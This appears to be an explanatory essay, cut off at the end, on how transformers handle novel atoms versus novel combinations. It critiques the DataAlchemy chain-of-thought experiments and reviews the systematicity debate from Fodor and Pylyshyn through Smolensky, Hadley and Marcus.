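# New atoms and new combinations in transformer models: what each test shows about compositionality

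## What counts as a new atom and what as a new combination

Compositionality is the property of a language, or of any other system of signs, in which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle, nothing else is needed to settle what the whole means. Philosophers use the principle mainly to explain how people understand sentences they have never met before. The usual explanation is that people know the words and the rules for combining them, and work out the rest. But a new word, such as "lugubrious", has to be explained to them. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples) combine known parts as speakers seem to. Experimenters now test this by giving a network either a new combination of familiar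 parts or an unfamiliar part.

A small invented language helps to keep these apart. It has twenty nouns, the number words "two" and "three", a plural ending and the joining word "and". The task is to write out whatever a phrase counts, so that "cat" becomes "cat", "two cats" becomes "cat cat", and "cat and two dogs" becomes "cat dog dog". If m(x) stands for the correct output for x, and N for any noun, the rules are:

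- m(two Ns) = m(N) m(N)
- m(three Ns) = m(N) m(N) m(N)
- m(A and B) = m(A) m(B)

Each noun also has an entry, such as m(cat) = cat. The output for a phrase depends only on its nouns' entries and its structure. These 24 building blocks give 60 simple phrases, 3,600 phrases with one "and", and 216,000 with two. A learner who has the entries and the three rules can handle all of these phrases, but could learn only a small fraction of them by memorising.

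An atom is the smallest unit that an experiment treats as a building block, and a combination is an arrangement of atoms. A combination is novel if it is absent from the training data but all its atoms occur there, and an atom is novel if it doesn't occur there at all. Compositional generalisation means handling novel combinations correctly by using known parts and rules. In *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a translation program that was trained on "red cars" and "blue balls" and should then be able to translate "red balls". They add that the program must have learned the components sufficiently in training, and they treat unknown words as a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction. Each of its test items pairs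 known primitives with a known rule in a way that did not occur in training, and the test excludes entirely unseen components.

Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, point out that the principle of compositionality doesn't determine what the atoms are. An analyst can treat "sleeps" as one unit or as "sleep" plus present tense, and can treat "a lot of" as a single unit. Experimenters have the same freedom. Li and colleagues, for example, count "he liked" in "the doctor he liked" as one atom. The choice can determine whether a test item contains a new atom or is only a new combination. Suppose the training data contain "cat" but never "cats". If "cats" is an atom, then "two cats" contains a new atom. If the plural ending is a separate atom and appears on other nouns in training, "two cats" is only a new combination. The toy language treats the plural ending as a separate atom.

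### How a transformer gets from "two cats" to "cat cat"

The transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. Such a model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To write a whole answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For the toy task, the text might be "two", "cat", "-s", "=", and the right continuation is "cat", "cat" and a mark that ends the answer.

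The network first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Every token in the vocabulary has one row, a list of numbers (a vector) called its embedding. The network then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The lookup doesn't use spelling, so if "cat" and "cats" were separate tokens, nothing in the table would connect them until training moved their rows closer together.

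Next comes attention, which lets the vector at one position take in information from others. In a simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of the textbook, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors up to that point:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

The dot product measures how similar two vectors are, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. A real transformer first multiplies each vector by learned matrices to get a "query" to compare with the "keys" of other positions, and "values" to add up. Training can therefore shape both which positions matter and what passes between them. In the toy phrase, the position of "=" has to use information from "two" and "cat". A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.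 Attention and the feedforward network together make up one layer. Large models stack 12 to 96 layers or more, and each layer adds its results to the running vector.

At the top, the network compares the final vector h with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. This step is the unembedding. Many models reuse the embedding matrix E for it, in which case the scores are $u = hE^T$, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. (The original transformer had two halves, an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output, but the lookup at one end and the scoring at the other work in the same way.)

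Training adjusts the numbers in all these matrices, the weights, to reduce the loss, which for each token is −log of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Every adjustment pushes the correct token's score up and the scores of all other tokens down. A token that is in the vocabulary but never occurs in training is never the correct one, so training only makes it less likely as an output. Its embedding stays at a random starting value or, if the model uses the same matrix for reading and scoring, moves only in ways that lower the token's score. A network could therefore apply the doubling rule correctly to every noun in its training data and still have no useful vector for reading a new noun and almost no chance of writing it.

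After training, the weights stay fixed, and they contain whatever the model has learned about "cat". A user can also put information into the prompt, the text that the model receives when it runs, and attention can carry that information to where the model uses it to produce the answer. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model loses the information when the conversation ends.

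### Subwords, training from scratch and held-out tests

Whether a word is new to a model depends partly on how the model's text is split into tokens. Earlier translation networks typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not process or produce any others. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) got around this limit by adapting byte pair encoding, a data compression method. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, so a model can still process "lower" as "low" and "er" even if the word never appeared in its training data. In the worst case, a word can be split into single letters.

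With subword tokens, an unfamiliar word is usually a new combination of old tokens. This helps the model copy the word, since it has trained vectors for all the pieces. It helps much less with meaning, because the meaning of a word like "lugubrious" can't be worked out from its pieces. Many small experiments use whole words instead. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) mention in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that COGS, a widely used set of English sentences paired with logical formulas, conventionally uses one token per word, so the network receives "painting" and "painted" as unrelated tokens.

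An experimenter also has to know what was in the training data, which is difficult for a large commercial model. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and it's hard to be confident that a given phrase, or even a made-up word, is absent from that much text. Many experiments on compositionality therefore use models trained from scratch, meaning only on the experiment's own data.

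The experimenter then holds some items out of training and tests the model on them. If the experimenter holds out a random half of the 3,660 toy phrases with at most one "and", every test phrase is new, but each noun has almost certainly occurred in training with both number words and on both sides of "and". This test is in-distribution, because its items come from the same draw as the training items. If the experimenter instead holds out every phrase in which "hen" has a number word or stands next to "and", the test is out-of-distribution, and the model has to use "hen" in ways that no training example does. Both tests consist of new combinations, but they differ in coverage, which is how fully the training data show each atom in each position and next to each other atom. A high score on the random half is much weaker evidence that the model composes than a high score on the "hen" phrases.

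### Five degrees of exposure

Words can be covered to different degrees, so the labels "known" and "new" are too coarse. The table below gives an example noun for each of five cases. It also includes a second version of the toy language, in which every noun has an arbitrary two-digit code: 41 for "cat", 07 for "dog", 62 for "hen", 15 for "owl". Both versions use the same rules for "two", "three" and "and".

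| Exposure | What training contains | Test phrase | Copying version | Code version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In many phrases | "cat" and "dog" with both number words and on both sides of "and" | three cats and two dogs | cat cat cat dog dog | 41 41 41 07 07 |
| Only alone | "hen" as a one-word input | two hens | hen hen | 62 62 |
| In only one role | "owl" after "and", never before it | two owls and cat | owl owl cat | 15 15 41 |
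| Absent, but defined in the prompt | no "mip"; the prompt gives "mip = mip" or "mip = 58" | two mips | mip mip | 58 58 |
| Absent, with no definition | no "dap" | two daps | dap dap | nothing fixes the code |

Only "mip" and "dap" are new atoms. "Cat", "hen" and "owl" all appear in new combinations, but some of these require more assumptions than others. "Three cats and two dogs" requires very few, since every part of the phrase was used in training. "Owl" appeared with number words in training, so the only further assumption is that it can also come before "and".

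"Hen" is harder because it appears in training only as a whole input, with the output "hen" (or 62). To get "two hens" right, the model has to treat "hen" as a noun like the others, not as a complete expression that never takes a number. Moisio and colleagues describe one test set in which the verb "jump" occurs in training only as a one-word command and another in which "hedgehog" occurs only as the subject of its sentence.

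People generalize this way all the time. Somebody who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake", a property that philosophers call systematicity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether everyone who understands "halfway closed" and "firmly believed" also understands "halfway believed". It is reasonable to expect systematicity only for words of the same category. The toy language provides little evidence about the category of "hen", but all of it suggests a noun, because every other one-word input is a noun that takes "two" and "three".

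With "mip", the noun's definition is in the prompt and the rule for "two" is in the weights, and the model has to combine them. Even a random, untrained embedding may be enough to find the definition, since the vectors for "mip" in the question and in the definition match. But the model must also be able to use the definition, and a network trained without any definitions has had no chance to learn how.

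### Whether the data fix the answer

In the copying version, "two daps" has a correct answer even though "dap" never appears in the training data, because the entry for every noun, seen or unseen, is the noun itself, m(N) = N. The code version has no such rule, so knowing that "cat" is 41 and "dog" is 07 doesn't let the model work out the code for "dap". If every noun has a different code, the twenty known nouns rule out twenty of the hundred two-digit codes, and the best possible learner would guess right one time in eighty.

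The copying data don't strictly fix the answer either. Twenty nouns that each map to themselves fit the copying rule, but they also fit a list of twenty separate entries, which gives no output for "dap". The same problem applies to novel combinations, since "two hens" could turn out to be an irregular exception. Any test of generalisation has to assume that the learner should prefer a short rule to a list. That seems fair with twenty examples of copying and no counterexample, but it would be much less fair with only two examples. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) offers a formal standard, on which a dataset is fair if it "exposes every function to all possible local inputs", but it is often enough to ask whether a careful reader could work out the answer from the training data and the prompt.

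New combinations can also fail this test. If the meaning of a pair of known symbols doesn't follow from its members, it can be as arbitrary as the meaning of a new word. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), pairs of marker numbers stand for operations. Training leaves out the pair (4, 3), which "does not have a natural target", so the experimenters have to designate one.

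A failure on a new atom therefore counts against a model only if the training data or the prompt determines the answer. A wrong output for "two daps" counts in the copying version but not in the code version. A wrong output for "two mips" counts in the code version if the prompt supplied the code and training taught the model to use definitions. Even a failure that counts may not be a failure to combine, because a model that can't write "dap dap" may just lack a usable vector for "dap".

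The scoring method can blur this further. In the code version, the data establish that the answer to "two daps" should contain the code for "dap" twice, but not what that code is. The output "66 66" follows this pattern and "66 07 3" doesn't, but both score zero on exact match, the share of outputs that are correct in every token. If a model regularly produced the designated code for a word that neither the training data nor the prompt had defined, it would be natural to suspect that the code had leaked into the training data.

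## Letters in new orders and letters never seen: the DataAlchemy experiment

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on new combinations and new atoms, and the models failed almost completely on both. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate results before it answers, is a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from the training data. But some of the tests had no answer that a model could have worked out, and others changed more than one thing at once.

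### Two operations on strings of four letters

The experimental set-up, DataAlchemy, uses the 26 capital letters as atoms. An "element" is a string of letters. Nearly all the strings have four letters, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 different ones. The models learn two operations, which the paper calls transformations:

- Rotation replaces every letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A becomes N, and N becomes A.
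- The cyclic shift moves every letter one place to the left and the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. (The paper's formal definition shifts to the right, but most of its worked examples shift to the left. The direction makes no difference to the argument.)

A query consists of a string and the names of the operations to apply, in order. For example, given ACIA and "rotate, shift", the model should first write NPVN, because rotation turns A into N, C into P and I into V. It should then write "shift", the remaining operation, and finally the answer, PVNN. This format ought to make the second step easy, because the model has just written the string and the operation it needs.

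Zhao and colleagues trained their models from scratch. The standard one follows the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but has only four layers, vectors of 32 numbers and about 68,000 weights. When the test queries resemble the training queries, it gets every token right. It has far fewer weights than there are strings, so it almost certainly doesn't store a separate answer for each one. It has probably learned to process the four letters more or less independently, which is a simple form of composition.

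Besides exact match, the paper reports two scores that give partial credit. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by its length, so 0 is perfect. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares runs of neighbouring tokens in the output and the correct text, and 1 is perfect.

### Known letters in new orders

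Zhao and colleagues kept the operations the same and changed the letters. One set of test strings put known letters into new orders, and another used only letters that appeared in no training string. Exact match was 100% on strings like those in training and 0 on both other sets, for every operation. BLEU also fell to 0 when the task was a single rotation or a single shift.

For answers this short, BLEU adds little information beyond exact match, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that every letter is wrong. Standard BLEU multiplies the scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four tokens. A four-letter answer contains only one run of four, so a single wrong letter can reduce the score to 0. The paper's results for other string lengths fit this explanation. On three-letter strings, the answers had a BLEU of 0 even though only about a quarter of the text needed editing.

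The failure on new orders also has more than one possible explanation. In the paper's example, the model trains on ABCD and is tested on BCDA. This is a new combination of known atoms, but it also puts every letter in a position where it did not occur in training. A transformer doesn't have to learn about letters and positions separately, so it can learn what to do with B in second place without learning anything about B in first place.

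The paper's own measure of difficulty treats these gaps as new atoms, since it counts a letter as novel if no training string had that letter in that position. BCDA therefore gets the same count as a string of four letters that never appeared in training. To test new orders alone, an experimenter would have to hold out strings while making sure that every letter still occurred in every position during training. The score of 0 here is at least as much evidence about coverage as about composition.

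Other tests in the paper involve similar gaps in training. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right, but a fifth letter is in a position that held no letter during training.

### Letters that no training string contained

In the published examples of the test on unseen letters, the training strings used only A to M and the test strings only N to Z. This test is fair for the shift, because the training examples moved thirteen letters one place to the left by the same rule, whichever letter it was. To turn NNNQ into NNQN, the model only has to copy the letters into their new positions.

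Rotation is different. The training data show that A becomes N, B becomes O and so on up to M, which becomes Z, but not what N to Z become. A person would use alphabetical order and count 13 places on from N, but for a model trained from scratch the letters are arbitrary tokens with no order. Even if the model were limited to one-to-one mappings from N–Z to A–M, 13! (about 6.2 billion) of them would fit the training data. Likewise, knowing the code for "cat" in the toy language did not help with "dap", because the codes were arbitrary.

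Rotation turns A–M into N–Z, so the supposedly unseen letters appear as outputs in the training data for most tasks. The table shows what a model can learn about them if its training queries use only A–M.

| Task | Where N–Z occur in training | Do the data fix the answer for NNNQ? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift once or twice | Nowhere | Yes, by copying |
| Rotate | In answers | No |
| Rotate, shift | In intermediate strings and answers | No, because the first step rotates N |
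| Shift, rotate | In answers | For the first step only |
| Rotate, rotate | In intermediate strings | Yes, because the second step turns N back into A |

N to Z are new atoms in the strict sense only in the tasks without rotation. These are also the tasks where the data determine the whole answer, since the models only have to copy letters, so failing them shows a shortcoming in the models. That shortcoming may be a lack of usable vectors for N to Z rather than an inability to combine.

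Two published errors suggest that the models could still carry out a sequence of steps. In one, a model received NNNQ with "shift, rotate". It should have written NNQN and then AADA, but it wrote AACE and then NNPR. The first step is wrong, but NNPR is the correct rotation of AACE. In the other, a model received NNNO with "rotate, rotate" and wrote RVQS, then EIDF. Again the first string is wrong and the second is its correct rotation. In both cases, the wrong intermediate string used only letters from the half of the alphabet that always appeared at that point in training, so the models misread the unfamiliar letters and filled in typical ones.

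### Known operations in new sequences

In the test on operations, Zhao and colleagues used familiar strings but changed the operations' sequence. The table shows their results for models that had to rotate twice, after four kinds of training. An exact match requires both the intermediate string and the answer to be correct.

| Sequences in training | What is new in the test | Exact match | Edit distance | BLEU |
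|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate | Nothing | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Shift–shift, rotate–shift and shift–rotate | The pair rotate–rotate | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Rotate–shift | Rotation as the second step | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Shift–shift | Rotation itself | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

A model trained only to shift strings cannot have learned what "rotate" means, so its score of 0 is not evidence about composition.

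The model trained only on rotate–shift had seen both operations in training, although the paper classes this case as partly out-of-distribution. But every training query named the same two operations in the same order, so the model could answer them all correctly while ignoring the names, and it seems to have done so. Given HUSP with "rotate, rotate", it rotated the string to UHFC, wrote "shift" as the remaining operation and shifted the string to HFCU. Models trained on two-step tasks also failed on tasks with one or three steps. One of them had learned to rotate twice. Given AABD to rotate once, it wrote eight letters of working and then AABD, which is what two rotations would give.

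The most informative result is the 0.01% accuracy on the one sequence of two operations left out of training. Training included the other three possible sequences, so both operations had occurred in both positions. The model produced every intermediate string correctly but got almost all the final answers wrong. Given AAAD, for example, it correctly produced NNNQ and listed a rotation as the remaining step, but then shifted the string instead and answered NNQN rather than AAAD.

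This failure does count against the model, because the correct second step was in effect part of its training data. The query QNNN with "shift, rotate" also leads to NNNQ with a rotation remaining, and from there to AAAD. A model that used only the line it had just written would have been repeating a step from training. But in training, a shift always came after a first rotation, and the model apparently followed that pattern instead of the name of the operation.

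The few correct answers fit this explanation too. Shifting a rotated string gives the same result as rotating it again only if the string alternates between two letters 13 places apart, like ANAN. There are 26 such strings, or 0.006% of the total, so a model that wrongly shifted every string would score 0.01% after rounding. Zhao and colleagues also point to ANAN as a coincidence of this kind.

It is unclear how far the result extends to other networks. Two operations allow only four two-step sequences, so if rotate–rotate is held out, a first rotation is always followed by a shift in the training data. With ten operations, a first rotation could still be followed by any of the nine others, so the model would have to read the operation names to fit its training data. Step-by-step models seem to recombine operations better when they learn more of them. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding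 the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, report mostly correct results on unseen sequences of five string operations, although they started from a much larger, pretrained model.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The opposite pattern appeared when a model trained only on rotate–shift was tested on shift–rotate. All its answers were correct, but all its intermediate strings were wrong. The two operations commute, meaning their order doesn't affect the result, so a model can apply them in the order it learned and still get the right answer. For example, ACIA becomes NPVN and then PVNN if the rotation comes first, and CIAA and then PVNN if the shift does.

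An experimenter who checked only the answers would have recorded perfect generalisation to a new sequence. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found that such equivalent sequences account for most of the apparent success of models that give only a final answer. They also found that gaps in coverage hurt models that write out their steps as well.

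A later version of the DataAlchemy paper adds a third operation that does not commute with the shift. Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four sequences that these two operations allow and tested them on the fourth. Exact match for the whole output stayed below 10%. In one case, the intermediate strings were again all correct, but most of the answers were wrong. A model trained on a single sequence and tested on the reverse order scored 0 on both the steps and the answers. This confirms that the earlier correct answers were due to commutation. Training on a single sequence is still a problem, because a model can fit such data without using the names.

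### What a little fine-tuning repairs

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned some models, training them a little further on new data. A share of new examples as small as 0.00015 was enough for the models to improve quickly on unseen sequences of operations. If that is a share of all 456,976 strings, it comes to about 69 examples. The models needed fewer examples when the new sequence was closer to the old ones.

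The paper describes fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases without fixing the lack of abstract reasoning. This is a fair description for sequences of operations, because each new sequence needs its own examples. But a model that learns a sequence from a few dozen strings and then applies it to many thousands of others has generalised across strings rather than memorised the answers. Where it already knew both operations, it may have needed to learn little more than which one to apply second.

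Zhao and colleagues varied the edit distance, in whole edits, between the training strings and new test strings. With fine-tuning, performance recovered quickly when the distance was small, but at three edits exact match levelled off at its lowest value. They take this as a sign that the models generalise only to very similar strings. Answer accuracy and step accuracy also rose at different rates during fine-tuning, so a model could get the answer right before it got the steps right, or the reverse.

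Three edits is a lot for four-letter strings, which can be at most four edits apart. Edit distance also reveals little about coverage. BCDA is only two edits from ABCD (delete the A at the front and add one at the end), but all four letters are in new positions. The limit may therefore reflect unfamiliar orders, unfamiliar positions or both. It applies to new combinations of known letters and doesn't measure how well fine-tuning works on entirely new letters.

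### The bound and the failure model

The paper supports its reading of the experiments with two theoretical results. One is an upper limit on a model's average loss on test data:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

R̂ is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest loss a single example can have. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. The inequality holds with probability 1 − δ. Its proof assumes only that the loss has a maximum, so the inequality applies to any learning system, not just to transformers or chains of thought.

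The bound is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures. An upper limit on the loss can show that a model will do well when Δ is small, but not that it will do badly when Δ is large. If none of the test queries could have occurred in training, as with a held-out sequence or an unseen letter, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. That is twice the largest possible loss, so the limit rules nothing out. The limit is also the same for new combinations as for new atoms.

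The other result is meant to describe when models fail. It uses the measure of difficulty mentioned above, which Zhao and colleagues call task generalisation complexity:

$$C = \alpha N_a + \beta N_f + \gamma s + c$$

N_a is the number of letters that are new to their position, N_f is the number of new operations, and s is 1 if the sequence of operations is new and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ set how much each kind of novelty counts, and c is a constant for the task. The claim is that above some threshold τ, the probability of a correct output falls exponentially:

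$$P(\text{correct}) \le e^{-\kappa(C-\tau)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\ln \pi_0}{\kappa}$$

The derivation starts from π₀, the probability of success when nothing is new, and multiplies it by a fixed factor below one for each new letter, for each new operation and for a new sequence. This assumes that each kind of novelty causes failures independently of the others. The exponential decline follows from this multiplication, so it is a result of the assumption rather than a finding about the models.

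The threshold τ is never positive, because κ is positive and the logarithm of the probability π₀ is at most zero. If the terms of the complexity C are nonnegative, C is too, so no query can lie below the threshold and the formula contains no point at which performance suddenly starts to collapse.

The experiments also show that the complexity formula does not account for whether a new sequence gives the same result as one seen in training. A model trained on three sequences and tested on rotate–rotate faces one new sequence, no new operations and no new letters. So does a model trained on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate. The formula gives both tests the same complexity, but the model gets 0.01% of answers right on the first and 100% on the second, because only shift–rotate gives the same result as a training sequence.

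### Larger models and a published objection

In his blog reply, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that the paper's conclusions about reasoning don't follow from its experiments. He regards the letter task as computation because it never requires a model to choose between approaches, or to notice a mistake and try something else. This is a reasonable objection to the paper's title, but it matters less for compositionality, because applying known operations in a new order tests composition whether or not it counts as reasoning.

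Goedecke also thinks a model with about 600,000 weights is too small, and he doubts the results would carry over to models with a billion or more. The later version of the paper partly answers this. Zhao and colleagues trained models of two designs, with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and found the same pattern of failures throughout. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter tasks. Both scored 100% on familiar sequences. On new sequences of known operations, Llama got 8.52% right and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored 0 in the two harder conditions.

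Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples drawn from very few sequences. That much repetition could teach a large model the same shortcut the small ones learned, even if the large model could have followed the instructions before fine-tuning. The result is therefore better evidence about what such training does than about what pretrained models can compose.

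His remaining objection is that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field. A human comparison would be especially useful for the tests with a single training sequence. Someone who had seen only rotate–shift, with meaningless symbols in place of the two names, might well keep using the same procedure when one of the symbols changed.

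Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with models trained from scratch in a controlled environment, and that the training data of the pretrained models are unknown. They still hold that the principles extend to large language models. For new sequences of operations, their evidence supports the narrower claim that models trained on two or three operations often repeat a familiar sequence even when the query specifies a different one.

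## Marcus's copying networks and the dispute over systematicity

The DataAlchemy models could not copy letters that no training string contained, although the shift required only copying. The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus had found the same kind of failure in much simpler networks in 1998 and traced it to the way they learn. He joined a dispute about whether neural networks can serve as models of the mind. Until then, the dispute had mostly concerned new combinations of known parts.

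### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple connected units. They started from the systematicity of language, pointing out that any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised phrases from a phrase book might know one sentence but not the other, because each phrase can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thought is systematic too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

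In the explanation given by Classical theories, as they call them, the mind manipulates structured symbols, much as a conventional computer does, and the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and any noun phrase can stand on either side of "loves", a mind that can build one thought can build the other.

In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, by contrast, a unit labelled "P and Q and R" may activate a unit labelled "P", but the label is only there for the reader, and the unit doesn't contain P as a part. The same network might have no connection from "P and Q" to "P". The architecture therefore allows a mind that can draw this inference from one, three or five joined statements but not from two, four or six, although people don't have gaps of this sort.

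A designer could add the missing units and connections by hand, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory must also supply a mechanism that enforces it. A designer could instead build a network whose states have parts and whose processes respond to those parts. They argue that such a network just implements a classical system, as a computer's circuits implement its programs, and that the explanation comes from the classical description.

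Their argument applies only to new combinations. They say explicitly that systematicity concerns syntax, not vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. By their standard, a network that fails on a new word may still be systematic.

The argument is also hard to test. It rests on everyday observations about speakers. It concerns what an architecture guarantees, whereas an experiment shows what one network learned from one dataset. Even if a trained network handled every new combination correctly, Fodor and Pylyshyn could still ask why training had to produce that result.

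### Smolensky's reply and the charge of mere implementation

The best-known reply builds on a method that Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, had presented shortly before. His tensor product representation gives each part of a structure a "filler" vector and each place in the structure a "role" vector. The network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, an operation written ⊗, and adds up the results:

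$$\text{John loves the girl} \;\to\; \text{John} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{girl} \otimes \text{loved}$$

Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), "lover" is (1, 0) and "loved" is (0, 1). The sum for "John loves the girl" is a grid of four numbers with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. For "the girl loves John", the columns swap. Multiplying the grid by the vector for "lover" recovers the person who is the lover. The method also works if the role vectors overlap, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, no single unit stands for John or for the lover, but the network can still recover both.

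This shows that a network can represent structure without a separate unit for every thought. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this was not enough, because systematicity would have to follow necessarily from the architecture. A designer can choose tensor products that represent both thoughts, but can just as well build a network that represents only one. In his 1997 paper *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor still rejected the solution and described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees.

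Others thought the dilemma itself was faulty. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so the presence or absence of structure could not be what divided the two camps. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argued that Smolensky's model explains systematic representation without implementing a classical system. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as implementation, which no test score can settle. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that modellers had by then proposed quite a few networks in answer to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether any of them met it.

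### Hadley's grades

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, made the question easier to test by asking how much the test sentences differed from the training sentences. He distinguished three grades of systematicity:

- A weakly systematic network can process new sentences if every word has occurred in every permissible position during training.
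- A quasi-systematic network can also process sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if "Tom" has already occurred as the object of a simple sentence.
- A strongly systematic network can process a known word in a position where it never occurred in training, whether in a simple or an embedded sentence.

These kinds of systematicity differ in which positions the training data covers for each word. In the toy language, "three cats and two dogs" requires only weak systematicity, because both nouns have occurred in all the relevant positions. "Two owls and cat" requires strong systematicity, because "owl" has never come before "and".

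Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic. In his example, a child at the zoo asks what an otter is, and her mother points to one and says "this is an otter". Soon afterwards the child says that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. "Otter" was a new atom a few minutes earlier, but her mother has supplied its meaning, so the child only needs to use it in a new grammatical position.

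He then examined networks that seemed to refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. Mark St. John and James McClelland had built one that worked out who did what to whom in simple sentences. Ten nouns, ten verbs, and active and passive forms gave 2,000 possible sentences. They trained the network on 1,750 and tested it on the other 250, and it got 97% of those right. But each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The training data would lack a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely in a random selection. The network had therefore almost certainly seen every noun in every position during training, so it had passed only a test of weak systematicity.

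In a longer article in 1994, Hadley reviewed six networks and found that none clearly demonstrated strong systematicity. Later networks did better. One learned two-thirds of its nouns either only as subjects or only as objects, and could still interpret them in the other position.

### A network that learned to copy even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, used a simpler task, in which the network receives a binary number and has to reproduce it. Each digit has its own input unit, on for 1 and off for 0, and its own output unit. Marcus used ten input units, ten output units and ten hidden units in between. When he trained the network on all 1,024 ten-digit numbers, it learned to copy them.

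Marcus then trained the network only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. In informal tests with a five-digit version, adults who saw such examples consistently said that 11111 should become 11111. The network copied the familiar digits but not the last one, so when given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples, but the network never extended copying to odd numbers.

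The reason lies in backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the weights. After each example, the weight from a unit a to an output unit j changes by

$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta\,\delta_j\,x_a, \qquad \delta_j = (t_j - o_j)\,o_j(1 - o_j)$$

Here η is the learning rate, x_a is the activity of unit a, o_j is the output the network produced, and t_j is the target, the output it should have produced.

The tenth input unit is always off during training. The learning rule multiplies each change to a weight between an input unit and a hidden unit by the input unit's activity, so the tenth unit's weights stay at their random starting values however many even numbers the network is trained on. When the unit comes on in the test, its effect on the rest of the network is arbitrary.

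The tenth output unit learns the wrong response because its target is always 0. Suppose it starts with an output of 0.5. The error signal is then (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from a hidden unit with activity 0.8 falls by 0.01. Each further example pushes the output down until it stays near 0 for almost any input.

The other nine outputs can't correct this, because the equation for output j contains no other unit's target or output. Nine lessons in copying don't add up to a general instruction to copy. (The outputs do share the hidden units, so they aren't completely independent. But the hidden units receive no useful signal from the tenth input that they could pass on.)

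An unused token in a transformer has the same two problems, one with its embedding and the other with its unembedding.

It is less clear that the network made a mistake. Marcus calls its answer "a perfectly reasonable induction", since the last digit was 0 in every training example. "Copy the first nine digits and write 0" is also a short rule, so the data favour copying less strongly here than they do for "two daps" in the toy language. The network also lacks information that people have. People see ten digits above ten digits and assume that the last digits in each row correspond. Nothing in the network marks the tenth output as the partner of the tenth input, so it would learn the task just as easily if an experimenter scrambled the order of the outputs. The experiment therefore shows that the network generalises differently from people, which is all Marcus needed for his argument about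 models of the mind.

### Inside and outside the training space

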